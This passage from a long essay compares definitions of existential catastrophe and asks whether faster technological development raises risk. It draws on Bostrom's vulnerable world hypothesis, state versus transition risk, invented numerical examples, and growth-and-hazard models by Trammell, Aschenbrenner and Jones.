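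Bostrom even considered whether mere delay could be an existential disaster. Many people alive today would like to live long enough to become posthuman. If a desirable future has to include as many of them as possible, then even a smooth transition that took eighty years would come too late for most, and would count as a disaster of the "shriek" type. Bostrom did not endorse that condition and left the underlying question of value unresolved. Depending on what "desirable" means, slow progress that eventually gets there could be harmless or among the worst things that could happen.

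After concluding that the greatest existential risks arise from advanced technology, he writes, "We should not blame civilization or technology for imposing big existential risks." His reason is that, under his definition, a failure to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster. Without technology, therefore, humanity's chances of avoiding existential disaster would be "nil".

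The conclusion follows, but only because of the definition. A surgeon could likewise define recovery as life after a successful operation. It would follow that no patient recovers without surgery, and that nobody should blame surgery for its risks, since refusing it guarantees failure. This would not help a patient decide whether to have surgery or live for thirty years with a bad knee. The patient would need to know how people fare with and without the operation, by a standard that both outcomes could meet.

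Even if one accepts the definition, the remark only compares developing technology with never developing it, so it isn't a reason to hurry. A society that reached maturity in 2,000 years would have avoided a crunch just as surely as one that reached it in 200. If the slower society took fewer risks on the way, its path would be better by Bostrom's definition.

### Three futures

Three imagined futures show how much the choice of definition matters. Cremer and Kemp describe two of them, extinction in a nuclear war and a billion sustainable years without major new technology. Torres describes the third, in which people decide not to create more advanced and dangerous technology. They live in "wonderful little green communities" where everyone is friendly, owns a kitten and watches the sunset, until the Earth can no longer support them.

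| Future | Bostrom's 2013 classification | Ord's definition | Extinction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear extinction | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| A billion sustainable years | Catastrophe | Depends on whether people could still change course | No catastrophe until the end |
| Contented green communities | Catastrophe | Depends on whether people could still change course | No catastrophe until the end |

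Human extinction through nuclear war would clearly fit the definition, though it may be hard to bring about. Ord says there was no known scientific pathway from all-out war with the arsenals of 2024 to human extinction, which is one reason he rated the existential risk from nuclear weapons low.

Bostrom's classification puts the billion sustainable years in the second class because humanity levels off, however free, equal and healthy the people are. Torres's communities are classified the same way if they never resume development, even though they gave it up willingly and are happy with the result. Torres finds it outrageous to put 800 million years of great lives in the same category as a nuclear war in which nine billion people starve.

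Ord's definition is harder to apply because it concerns the destruction of humanity's potential, meaning the whole set of futures open to it. People who do without new machines but could build them if they wished have not destroyed any of that potential. If they lost the necessary knowledge and could never recover it, or if a regime made research impossible for ever, they would have lost much of their potential, though they might still be perfectly happy. Under Ord's definition, the classification therefore depends on whether the inhabitants could change their minds, which neither Cremer and Kemp nor Torres specifies.

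If existential risk means only extinction, the question does not arise for a very long time, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable and the inhabitants of both peaceful futures die out. Torres imagines them dying "with dignity" as the oceans evaporate. Whether this is a natural end or an avoidable disaster depends on whether they could have moved elsewhere, so even this definition needs some idea of what counts as premature extinction.

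Both peaceful futures also require remarkable safety from nature. At Ord's natural risk of one in 10,000 per century, humanity could expect to last about a million years, and its chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, would be effectively zero. The risk would have to fall to about one in 14 million per century to give even odds of lasting that long. The inhabitants would need either extraordinary luck or good protection against asteroids, volcanoes and disease. Existing technology might be enough for the asteroids, since Bostrom thought a nuclear explosion would have a good chance of diverting one that was spotted early enough.

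This is a better argument against giving up technology than Bostrom's argument from the definition, because evidence about natural hazards could support or refute it. But people who face only natural risks can expect to survive for about 10,000 centuries, compared with six under a constant risk of one in six per century. Someone could therefore accept that humanity will one day need better defences against volcanoes and still see no reason to hurry with technologies that might kill everyone this century.

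### Keeping the choice open

Balwit's *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* suggests how to avoid the awkward verdicts on the peaceful futures. According to Balwit, longtermists object to the permanent loss of options, not to people declining to use them. Bostrom wanted to avoid "permanent foreclosure of any possibility" of transforming human nature, and Ord was worried about "forever preserving humanity as it is now". On this reading, both want later generations to be able to decide whether to become posthuman, and neither wants to force anyone to do so.

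This fits Ord well, but Bostrom only in part. Bostrom cautiously wrote that foreclosing the possibility "may" be an existential catastrophe, which is a claim about options, but his four classes concern what actually happens. If every generation for a billion years voted freely against further development, humanity would fail to reach maturity even though no one had ever foreclosed the possibility. It would be odd to call this a catastrophe, since it would not have happened at any particular moment. Greaves's version, based on expected value, gives a more sensible result for a temporary halt. If a world moratorium on new technology had a 60 per cent chance of ending within a century, and the delay itself lost little value, the moratorium would reduce the expected value of the future by at most about 40 per cent, which is below even the lower of her suggested thresholds.

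Balwit also denies that humanity's potential has to involve posthumans or space travel. Some longtermists hope for both, but others might see potential fulfilled in an "earth-based humanity" that keeps its bodies and spends the next billion years on a more peaceful, equal and healthy planet. This is almost exactly the future that Cremer and Kemp describe. A longtermist can therefore regard this future as a triumph, even though Bostrom's classification counts it as an existential catastrophe. Balwit is right that longtermism doesn't require a single vision of the future, but this means two longtermists could both use the term "existential risk" and want to prevent opposite things.

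Defenders of the appeal to choice also rarely acknowledge that new technology can take options away as permanently as a ban can. Bostrom gives an example in his account of whimpers, in which a posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value. He imagines a race to colonise space, won by whoever spends every resource on sending out more colonisers. Once it began, he writes, it could be difficult or impossible to halt, which could leave later generations without the option of a quieter universe. Similarly, a government that released a self-copying organism into the wild might be unable to remove it if it later regretted the decision.

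A person who wants future people to keep their options has reason to worry about both irreversible inventions and irreversible stagnation. These concerns can conflict. A treaty that permanently banned some class of research would protect people from its results but also take away their chance to use them. Keeping the option open means preserving the knowledge and perhaps the laboratories, which also preserves some of the danger.

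### The long reflection

Ord proposes postponing disagreements about the future. His "grand strategy" for humanity, as The New York Review of Books calls it, has three steps. Humanity should first reach existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. It should then hold a "long reflection", a patient collective discussion of what it wants to become. It should start working to achieve its potential only after that discussion.

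Balwit presents the long reflection as an ideal that may never come about, but thinks it shows that Ord does not claim to know how the discussion should end. Torres calls the long reflection "truly one of the silliest ideas" they have come across. Cremer and Kemp make a more useful criticism. They argue that the first step depends on the outcome of the second, because people cannot know they have escaped the threats to humanity's potential until they have worked out what that potential is.

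Cremer and Kemp consider the argument that people can agree to prevent some catastrophes without agreeing on what makes a future good. Almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike would remove many good futures whatever one thinks is good. They accept this argument for extinction but think it soon fails for other outcomes. One cannot identify a dystopia without deciding what makes a society bad. It is also not obvious why a permanent return to life without farming, which they say is what Ord means by the collapse of civilisation, should destroy humanity's potential. Someone who cares mainly about freedom, equality or virtue might think that foragers could have plenty of all three.

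A trustee who looks after a house for a small child is in a similar position. The trustee can insure the house against fire without knowing what the child will want at thirty. But if someone offers to buy the garden and build a factory on it, the trustee has to weigh money against trees and quiet, and cannot put off the decision until the child grows up. The circularity is a serious problem only for the decision about the garden. Most decisions about new technology are more like that one, because they involve benefits as well as dangers and because waiting is also a choice.

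Cremer and Kemp make the same point about pace. Two people could agree on every fact about what a technology will do and still disagree about how fast to develop it. Someone who thinks humanity's potential lies in overcoming its biological limits will see slower progress as a risk, while someone who doesn't may see faster progress as one. Ord promises time to think once "we" have steered humanity to safety. Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are, since those people will have to make many of these choices before the thinking begins.

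### Studying extinction separately

Cremer and Kemp therefore propose dividing the subject into four fields. Some scholars would study the ethics of extinction, asking how bad it would be and why. Others would study what the paper calls existential ethics, comparing different forms of society and considering what humanity's potential might be. The other two fields, one on the causes of global catastrophes and one on the causes of extinction, would be as close to ordinary science as the subject allows.

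The advantage is clearest where people disagree about values but not facts. Balwit asks readers to imagine that everyone on Earth turns out to be sterile. Besides the grief of those who had wanted children, Balwit sees a further loss, because no one would be left to enjoy music or laugh at a joke. Torres denies this further loss, since people who never exist cannot miss anything. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, likewise holds that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it prevents future lives. All three could still work together to estimate the probability that an engineered virus would make everyone sterile.

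A clearer division might also prevent some common mistakes. Cremer and Kemp note that journalists repeatedly report Ord's one in six as the chance of human extinction, although his figure also includes collapse and dystopia. Under the proposal, researchers could still study survivable disasters, because global catastrophes would have their own field, and they would not first have to show that a disaster would threaten technological maturity.

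But even a study limited to extinction depends on values. Suppose that people gradually replaced their bodies and brains with machines until no biological humans remained. A researcher who studied the survival of *Homo sapiens* would have to record an extinction, while Bostrom could record a success, because his definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life". Choosing between them requires deciding who counts as a descendant of humanity, which data about the machines cannot settle. Cremer and Kemp concede that risk analysis will always depend partly on values, and that some debate about good societies is necessary to judge whether a preventive measure's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

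Their division is still useful for studying rapid technological development. Researchers could ask how doubling the pace of biotechnology would change the chance of a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, or all of it, without first agreeing on whether a world that stopped inventing things would be a tragedy.

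## Whether speed itself adds to the risk

Doubling the pace of biotechnology would bring the same discoveries in half the time. If one of them would cause a catastrophe whenever it arrived, speed changes only when the catastrophe happens. Anyone who counts speed as a hazard in its own right therefore needs to explain why the same inventions would do more harm when they come close together.

The example of cars suggests that how fast a technology arrives can itself add to the risk. A town that acquires ten thousand cars over thirty years can build pavements, train drivers and pass laws against drinking at the wheel. If the same town acquired them in a single summer, it would have no time for any of this, so more people would die in the first few years.

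### The urn of inventions

The best-known model of dangerous invention initially leaves out speed. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to pulling balls out of a giant urn, where each ball is an idea or invention. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixture of good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and nobody can put a ball back.

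Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they have left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his term for the way the world is now organised. States cannot police their territory well enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everybody condemns. States also have no reliable mechanism for cooperating on global problems, particularly when their own security is at stake. People's motives vary widely; many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

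Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He chose a threshold far short of existential catastrophe because he thinks people could reasonably accept drastic measures, such as much heavier surveillance, to prevent even this level of harm. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

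In the urn model alone, pace doesn't affect whether people find a black ball, since a hundred draws are as likely to include one over a decade as over a century. Pace starts to matter when Bostrom adds that vulnerabilities can open and close. A vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the dangerous technique, and closes when protection becomes affordable or society loses the ability to use the technique. While it is open, each month may carry its own chance of disaster.

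Even a month's delay could therefore matter, and Bostrom uses this against scientists who say that somebody else would make the discovery anyway. He points out that if a scientist's work did not affect when the discovery was made, it would be a waste of time and money.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by what would bring about the devastation, and haste matters in a different way in each.

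In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes too easy. Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. No single person could destroy civilisation this way, but hundreds of people might each destroy a city, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened. A more destructive weapon could threaten civilisation even if it were harder to make. If a small nuclear bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that killed billions from one release, Bostrom expects that civilisation would last only a few years. He also notes that a new technique may at first require experts and special equipment. During this period, laboratories could screen their staff and governments could prepare broader defences. If the tools improved faster,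 this period would be shorter.

A Type-2a vulnerability gives powerful actors, usually states, an incentive to do something devastating. Bostrom's example is a nuclear rivalry in which whoever strikes first is safe from retaliation. The Cold War had a milder version of this in its early years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but nuclear strategists widely believe that neither side could reliably hit back after a surprise attack until the mid-1960s, when missile submarines helped make this possible. Before then, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. The defence, which was itself a weapon, came about fifteen years after the hazard. It may also have been weaker than people thought, since a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled a period when his side could account for every Soviet missile submarine, in port or at sea.

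In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. Global warming would qualify if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide and the world faced 15 or 20°C of warming instead of 3. The faster a harmful product spreads, the less time governments have to agree on limits before the damage builds up.

A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden danger that careful people would overlook. For example, a particle-physics experiment might in principle turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Analysts put the chance at practically nil, but Bostrom worries that analysts make mistakes. Before the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of about 6 megatons and no more than 8. The bomb yielded 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the yield.

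Bostrom also returns to the first atomic test. He imagines that the bomb's builders had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that another ten years of study would have confirmed or ruled out the danger. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get a bomb first. No defence could have helped if the atmosphere had caught fire, and by rushing they would have lost the chance to find out in time whether it would. Because rivalry caused the rush, Bostrom counts the case as Type-2a.

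### State risk and transition risk

A state risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition. A transition risk comes from making a change, and does not grow just because the change is put off. Suppose a hiker is standing under a cliff that sheds rocks, and the only way out is across an old rope bridge. The falling rocks are a state risk, because she is more likely to be hit the longer she waits, and crossing the bridge is a transition risk. If she hurries, she spends less time under the cliff but has less time to check the ropes.

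Natural dangers are mostly state risks. *State vs. step risk*, an online reference entry that traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. People therefore have a general reason to end a state risk as soon as they can. The arrival of very powerful AI is perhaps the clearest transition (or step) risk. According to the entry, there is no general presumption for or against delaying a transition of this kind, and whether to delay depends on the case.

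A society that rushes to escape one dangerous state can end up in a worse one, because many technologies bring both a transition risk and a lasting state risk. The first atomic test was a transition risk, and the nuclear arsenals that followed have been a state risk ever since. Bostrom also allows that some "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, may have no possible defence. Inventing one of these would leave the world permanently vulnerable.

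### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows how the two kinds of risk trade off against each other. Suppose twenty dangerous technologies arrive one after another. Each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe on arrival, or 0.1 per cent if a defence against it has had three years to mature. Researchers can start on each defence only when the previous technology arrives, because until then they cannot foresee the next one.

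If nobody ever builds defences, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup> = 18.2 per cent

at any speed. With defences, pace makes a large difference. One arrival every five years lets every defence mature, and the total falls to 1 − 0.999<sup>20</sup>, or 2.0 per cent. One arrival every six months lets none of them mature, and the total stays at 18.2 per cent.

Now add a state risk, perhaps from existing weapons, that lasts until the series ends. The slow series takes a hundred years and the fast one takes ten, so the slow path has ten times the exposure. At 0.1 per cent a year, the slow path's total is

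1 − 0.999<sup>20</sup> × 0.999<sup>100</sup> = 11.3 per cent,

while the fast path's is 19.0 per cent. At 0.3 per cent a year, the order reverses. The table adds an intermediate pace, one arrival every three years, which is just slow enough for every defence to mature.

| Pace (invented figures) | Length of series | No state risk | State risk of 0.1% a year | State risk of 0.3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
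| One every five years | 100 years | 2.0% | 11.3% | 27.4% |
| One every three years | 60 years | 2.0% | 7.7% | 18.1% |
| One every six months | 10 years | 18.2% | 19.0% | 20.6% |

Speed affects the risk here because defences lag behind hazards, and whether going faster helps or harms depends on the state risk. The five-year and six-month paces are equally dangerous when the state risk is about 0.2 per cent a year. The three-year pace is safer than the other two at either of the state risks in the table. Once the defences have had time to mature, further delay only adds exposure to the state risk.

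The case for hurrying also assumes that the state risk ends when the twentieth technology arrives. If the old weapons are still there afterwards, the fast path gains nothing by finishing early. With a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the fast path's total risk over the same hundred years would then be 26.0 per cent, against 11.3 per cent for the slow path.

The result would also change if researchers could see each technology coming three years ahead. Every defence would then be ready even at the six-month pace, and the fast path's total at 0.1 per cent a year would drop from 19.0 to 3.0 per cent, although the inventions would arrive just as quickly.

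### Sooner or more likely

In the version without defences, faster development leaves the total chance of catastrophe at 18.2 per cent but makes the danger arrive sooner. In the first ten years, the slow path produces two technologies and a 2.0 per cent chance of catastrophe, while the fast path produces all twenty and the full 18.2 per cent. An estimate for a fixed period, like Ord's for the next hundred years, can therefore rise with the pace of invention even if the chance that a catastrophe ever happens stays the same.

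An earlier catastrophe is still worse than a later one. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers a burst of progress that puts everything, from science to social norms, one year ahead. If humanity ends at a fixed time, such as when the sun dies, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the much better final level. If humanity is instead destroyed by something it invents, the end also comes a year sooner, and the skipped year is lost. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* separates such one-off advances from true speed-ups, and finds that both do harm if they bring forward the end of humanity.

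For a species that might last a million years, though, losing one year matters little compared with even a slight rise in the chance of losing nearly all of them. The more serious objection to speed is that it makes a catastrophe more likely.

### How large the state risk is

Actual estimates of state risk are far below the break-even point in the invented example. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) adds up Ord's figures for natural disasters, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics, and gets about 0.003 per cent a year. If that is right, the slow path in the example would have a total risk of 2.3 per cent and the fast path 18.2 per cent.

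McAleese uses the figure to ask whether people should delay superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds. Waiting would give researchers more time to make sure its goals fit human values. He guesses that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower this chance by about one percentage point. On these guesses, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

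But people who wait for AI may face other new technologies without its help. McAleese, again using Ord's estimates, puts the combined risk from engineered pandemics and other inventions at about 8 per cent over the century. He thinks accelerating AI could reduce total risk if these dangers turned out to be greater than the danger from AI, or were growing. Spread evenly, 8 per cent a century is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, so on his figures delay would keep reducing total risk until research became about ten times less productive. The calculation depends on the guesses of 50 per cent and one point a year, both of which McAleese calls very uncertain.

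Bostrom also judged the state risk before AI to be low compared with the transition risk from AI itself. *Superintelligence 27*, a post for a reading group on his 2014 book, gives the "Great Filter" as a reason to doubt this. The filter is whatever has kept the visible universe empty of other spacefaring civilisations. If it is still ahead of humanity and is something other than AI, waiting could be much more dangerous than Ord's figures suggest. But it may equally be in the past, for instance at the origin of life, in which case it is no reason to hurry.

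The size of the state risk also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. Over about four decades, that is a risk of more than 1.5 per cent a year. Other scholars he cites think the chance of war was always very low. If the higher estimate is roughly right, the present state is very dangerous for people who give great weight to disasters that humanity would survive, and they could have more reason to hurry than people who worry only about existential risk. This is awkward for critics who want researchers to count both survivable harm and the hazards of speed. But it would be a reason to hurry only with technologies that might end the nuclear danger, and most inventions have no prospect of doing that.

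Bostrom describes a more extreme version, the "bleeding world hypothesis", in which the present state is already losing value at a high rate. Someone might believe this because they care mainly about people now alive, who are ageing and dying while they wait for better medicine. For them, slow technological development loses a lot of value even if it carries no risk of catastrophe.

### Whether defences keep up

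In the invented example, technologies arrive ten times faster on the fast path, while defences still take three years. If defences also developed ten times faster, they would mature in under four months, in time for the next arrival. The fast path would then have a total risk of 3.0 per cent at the lower state risk, compared with 11.3 per cent for the slow path. Developing defences six times faster would be enough to have them ready in time, because three years of work would take six months.

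*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if every historical process accelerated equally, the same events would happen sooner and history would otherwise be unchanged. The formal model in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) even suggests that a general acceleration typically lowers total risk, unless policy fails badly enough or speed contributes directly to the danger.

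Defenders and attackers often use the same tools, so faster technological development is likely to speed up defences somewhat too. *Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk* (Schiffer, 2022) considers how a large quantum computer could speed up much of chemistry by simulating molecules too complex for ordinary computers. Researchers could then replace some slow and costly experiments with calculations. This would help scientists who develop medicines, but it might also help those who alter viruses to make them more infectious, since they could do part of the work outside a laboratory.

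Schiffer expects effects in both directions, but argues that a broad acceleration of technology without better governance would increase existential risk, because the risk is already unsustainably high. An unsustainable level of risk does not establish much about speed, since the total risk could still be the same at any pace, as in the example without defences. The argument therefore depends on its other premise, that governance will fall behind.

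There is good reason to expect that speed itself will add to the risk. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years. This is like keeping technology at its historical pace but having everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In the compressed decade, the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one person's judgement in hindsight, but it concerns a choice he had helped to make.

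Treaties take much longer than decisions in a crisis. According to Bostrom, somebody first has to explain why an agreement is needed, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up the bodies that will carry them out. One reluctant country can hold up the rest, and by the time it agrees another may have changed its mind. He points out that several decades of effort brought only limited nuclear disarmament, although the arms race had cost more than ten trillion dollars and both superpowers accepted that the danger was real. Meanwhile, the time between a new danger becoming obvious and protection having to be ready could be very short, or even negative if the disaster comes before everyone accepts that there is a danger.

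Institutions can succeed, as Bostrom acknowledges: the Montreal Protocol dealt with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But for speed to be harmless, institutions would have to work faster whenever technology developed faster, and a parliament or a court cannot easily work ten times as fast just because a laboratory does. Some technical defences have a similar limit. Researchers might design a vaccine in days, but a trial still has to run long enough to see who falls ill.

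Delay can also widen the gap. McAleese discusses a "hardware overhang", in which computers become cheap and powerful before anyone works out how to build a superintelligent AI on them. Once someone did, many small groups could copy it at about the same time, including some with no money for safety work. Superintelligent AI would be easier to supervise if it arrived earlier, when only a few large organisations could afford the computers. McAleese still doubts that AI development should be rushed, since that would leave less time for safety research, and suggests slowing hardware progress instead. Waiting helps only if people become better at handling dangerous inventions in the meantime. If governments are growing less competent or less willing to cooperate, society will be less able to handle the same invention in thirty years than it is today.

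### Whether the past counts as evidence

Some people think history shows directly that rapid development is dangerous. *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, a 2021 forum post, tries to justify concern about AI with as few assumptions as possible. It argues that humans have gained a great deal of power over the past few thousand years, and that existential risk is much higher now than it was then. AI is likely to give humans more power within years or decades, whether or not they later lose control of it, so by default people should expect existential risk to rise again. The post leaves the risk from AI out of the historical trend to avoid circular reasoning, and it accepts that some increases in power have made humanity safer.

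A reader objected that the argument was circular. Progress had created no identifiable existential risk until about 1945. Michael Faraday's nineteenth-century discoveries about electricity may have been a necessary step towards dangerous AI, but only someone who already believes that AI is dangerous would say that Faraday made the world riskier. On this view, past progress was necessary for the present danger to arise but isn't evidence that the danger exists. The reader added that most inventions make humanity safer because they provide more ways to cope with threats such as a meteor impact.

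The defence was that no existential catastrophe can have happened yet, since nobody would be here to discuss it. Like rapid development, engineered pathogens have never caused one, but people still have reason to fear them. According to this reply, the danger comes from combining powerful technology with a humanity that cannot coordinate its actions. On this view, giving such a humanity the precursors of a weapon adds to the risk even before the weapon exists, and the results of rapid development so far are evidence of this.

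The charge of circularity is too strong. Without AI, the trend still includes nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and a person can think both are dangerous without having any opinion about AI. They provide a small amount of evidence, all of it recent, that great technological power can be dangerous. The objector is right that the earlier part of the trend adds almost nothing, because ten thousand years of growing power show growing risk only if each step is judged by what it eventually led to.

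Neither side separates the risk of having powerful technology from the risk of gaining it quickly. Almost every motorway crash involves someone who has learnt to drive, but that does not show that intensive driving courses cause crashes. Testing that would mean comparing people who learnt in a week with people who learnt over a year. Humanity has only one history, so nobody can compare it with one in which physicists took two centuries to get from discovering radioactivity to building the bomb.

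The closest such comparison comes from smaller societies. Bostrom suggests that the inventions that let Europeans cross oceans and project force could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Europeans had developed their ships and guns over centuries, with time to build defences against one another, while the peoples they invaded encountered this technology all at once. The case is better evidence about sudden arrival than about the long trend. But the invaders also brought new diseases and meant to take the land, so we cannot tell from it how much of the devastation a slower arrival would have prevented.

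## Economic models of growth and catastrophe

Economists use models to study how growth affects existential risk, because nobody can rerun history with slower growth. In these models, growth creates dangers but also wealth, which people can spend on protecting themselves. The economists ask different questions, so it helps to compare their models on a single one. If the world suddenly gained the technology it would otherwise have had in ten years, and growth then continued at its usual rate, would humanity be more or less likely ever to suffer an existential catastrophe?

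### Wealth that buys safety

The best-developed argument that acceleration lowers the risk comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner. They start from the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe in a given year. If X is the sum of the hazard over all future years, then

chance that a catastrophe ever happens = 1 − e<sup>−X</sup>.

If the hazard never falls below some fixed level, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain. If development stopped and the hazard stayed at 0.1 per cent a year, there would be a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe within about 690 years. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard falls towards zero quickly enough.

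In the simplest version, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, so faster progress means spending less time at each dangerous level. Goff (2025) compares this to squeezing a graph of risk from the side, which keeps the peak at the same height but reduces the area under the curve. However, this version gives no reason to expect that technology will ever become safe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner find a reason in what people are willing to pay. In their second version, society could consume an amount A, which grows by 2 per cent a year along with technology. It actually consumes a fraction x and gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard is

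hazard = k × A<sup>α</sup> × x<sup>β</sup>,

where k is a constant. Because α is positive, new technology makes the world more dangerous if people do nothing about it. Because β is larger than α, people can always make themselves safer by holding their consumption steady and putting all the gains from growth into protection. An imaginary planner chooses x at each date to maximise well-being, giving less weight to the future.

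The planner's choices make the hazard rise and then fall, like the curve that some economists draw for pollution. Poor societies gain so much from extra consumption that they accept the new dangers that come with it. In a rich society, extra consumption adds little to a life that is already worth a great deal, so people give up more of it to stay alive. The strength of this effect depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and if γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. In the model, humanity can survive indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1.

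Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with γ at 1.5 and a present hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, which rises for about another 25 years before falling. These figures give humanity about a 65 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for good. A ten-year leap raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, because people skip ten years of danger, but it also raises the chance of a catastrophe in the first decade from 1.1 to 1.3 per cent.

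The gain is small because most of the danger comes during a very long decline after the turning point, when the hazard eventually falls by only about 0.4 per cent a year. The years before the turning point contribute less than a tenth of X. Even this slow decline requires the share of potential output that people consume to keep halving about every 58 years. Consumption still grows, but at 0.8 per cent a year instead of 2.

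The argument holds only if safety measures keep up with technology. Suppose instead that governments tightened their rules on the same dates as they would have without the leap. After the leap, technology would be 22 per cent ahead at every date. With the same parameters, X would also be 22 per cent higher, and the chance of survival would fall from 65 to 59 per cent instead of rising by 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme example, in which protection improves over time regardless of technology and a large enough acceleration makes catastrophe certain. They accept that policy may be far from optimal, but think it would have to fail badly and for a long time before slowing down became the safer choice.

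The first version of the model, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2020, tied risk to how much people consume. Thornley reports an objection by the philosopher David Thorstad that the most worrying risks probably come from what people invent. In the newer version, technology raises the hazard directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this meets the objection. It does so only in part, because they still have to assume that β is larger than α, which means that people can always buy enough protection from whatever they invent. If they cannot, catastrophe is unavoidable in the model unless consumption falls to zero. In an early draft, Aschenbrenner warned that humanity might be unable to avert a catastrophe if risk grew strongly with the size of the economy and safety research quickly ran into diminishing returns.

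### When the danger comes from inventing

So far the danger has come from having a technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider transition risk, which comes from developing it, by adding the pace of progress to the equation:

hazard = k × A<sup>α</sup> × pace<sup>ζ</sup> × x<sup>β</sup>.

Here ζ measures how steeply the annual hazard rises with the pace of invention. Suppose ten years' worth of inventions arrive in five years, while safety measures stay the same. The annual hazard is 2<sup>ζ</sup> times as high but lasts half as long, so the total hazard is multiplied by 2<sup>ζ−1</sup>. The total stays the same if ζ is 1, falls by 29 per cent if ζ is 0.5, and doubles if ζ is 2. One reason to think ζ is above 1, at least when inventions come quickly, is that some defences need a fixed number of years to mature.

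Acceleration looks better again when a planner adjusts safety measures. With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, as in the earlier illustration, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 5 and people have already begun to spend on safety. This limit is generous partly because of an assumption that one safety measure can cover any number of experiments. Monitoring sewage for new viruses works that way, but protective equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their equation exaggerates the effect.

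In a version dated December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which growth rate would minimise total risk, and find that it is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, concludes that "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But it also quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner as saying that the safest growth rate can be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In that case, a society can grow too fast as well as too slowly, and the safest rate could be positive but still lower than the present one.

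### How much risk growth is worth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much danger people should accept in return for growth. In the basic model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, advanced AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a chance δ of killing everyone. After T years,

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e<sup>−δT</sup>.

In Jones's model, people should keep using the AI until another year's growth is no longer worth the expected loss of life. Jones notes that American policymakers value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the average American's annual consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer. They should stop using the AI when the ratio equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which is 10 if growth is 10 per cent a year and the risk is 1 per cent.

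Under these assumptions, the result depends heavily on the curvature γ. If γ is 1, consumption must grow 55-fold before the ratio rises from six to ten, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. If γ is 2, consumption need only grow by 57 per cent, so people should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. If the risk is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, they should not start in either case, because they should stop when the ratio reaches five and it is already six.

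Jones also considers a single gamble in which everyone either dies at once or enjoys the benefits of AI from then on. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
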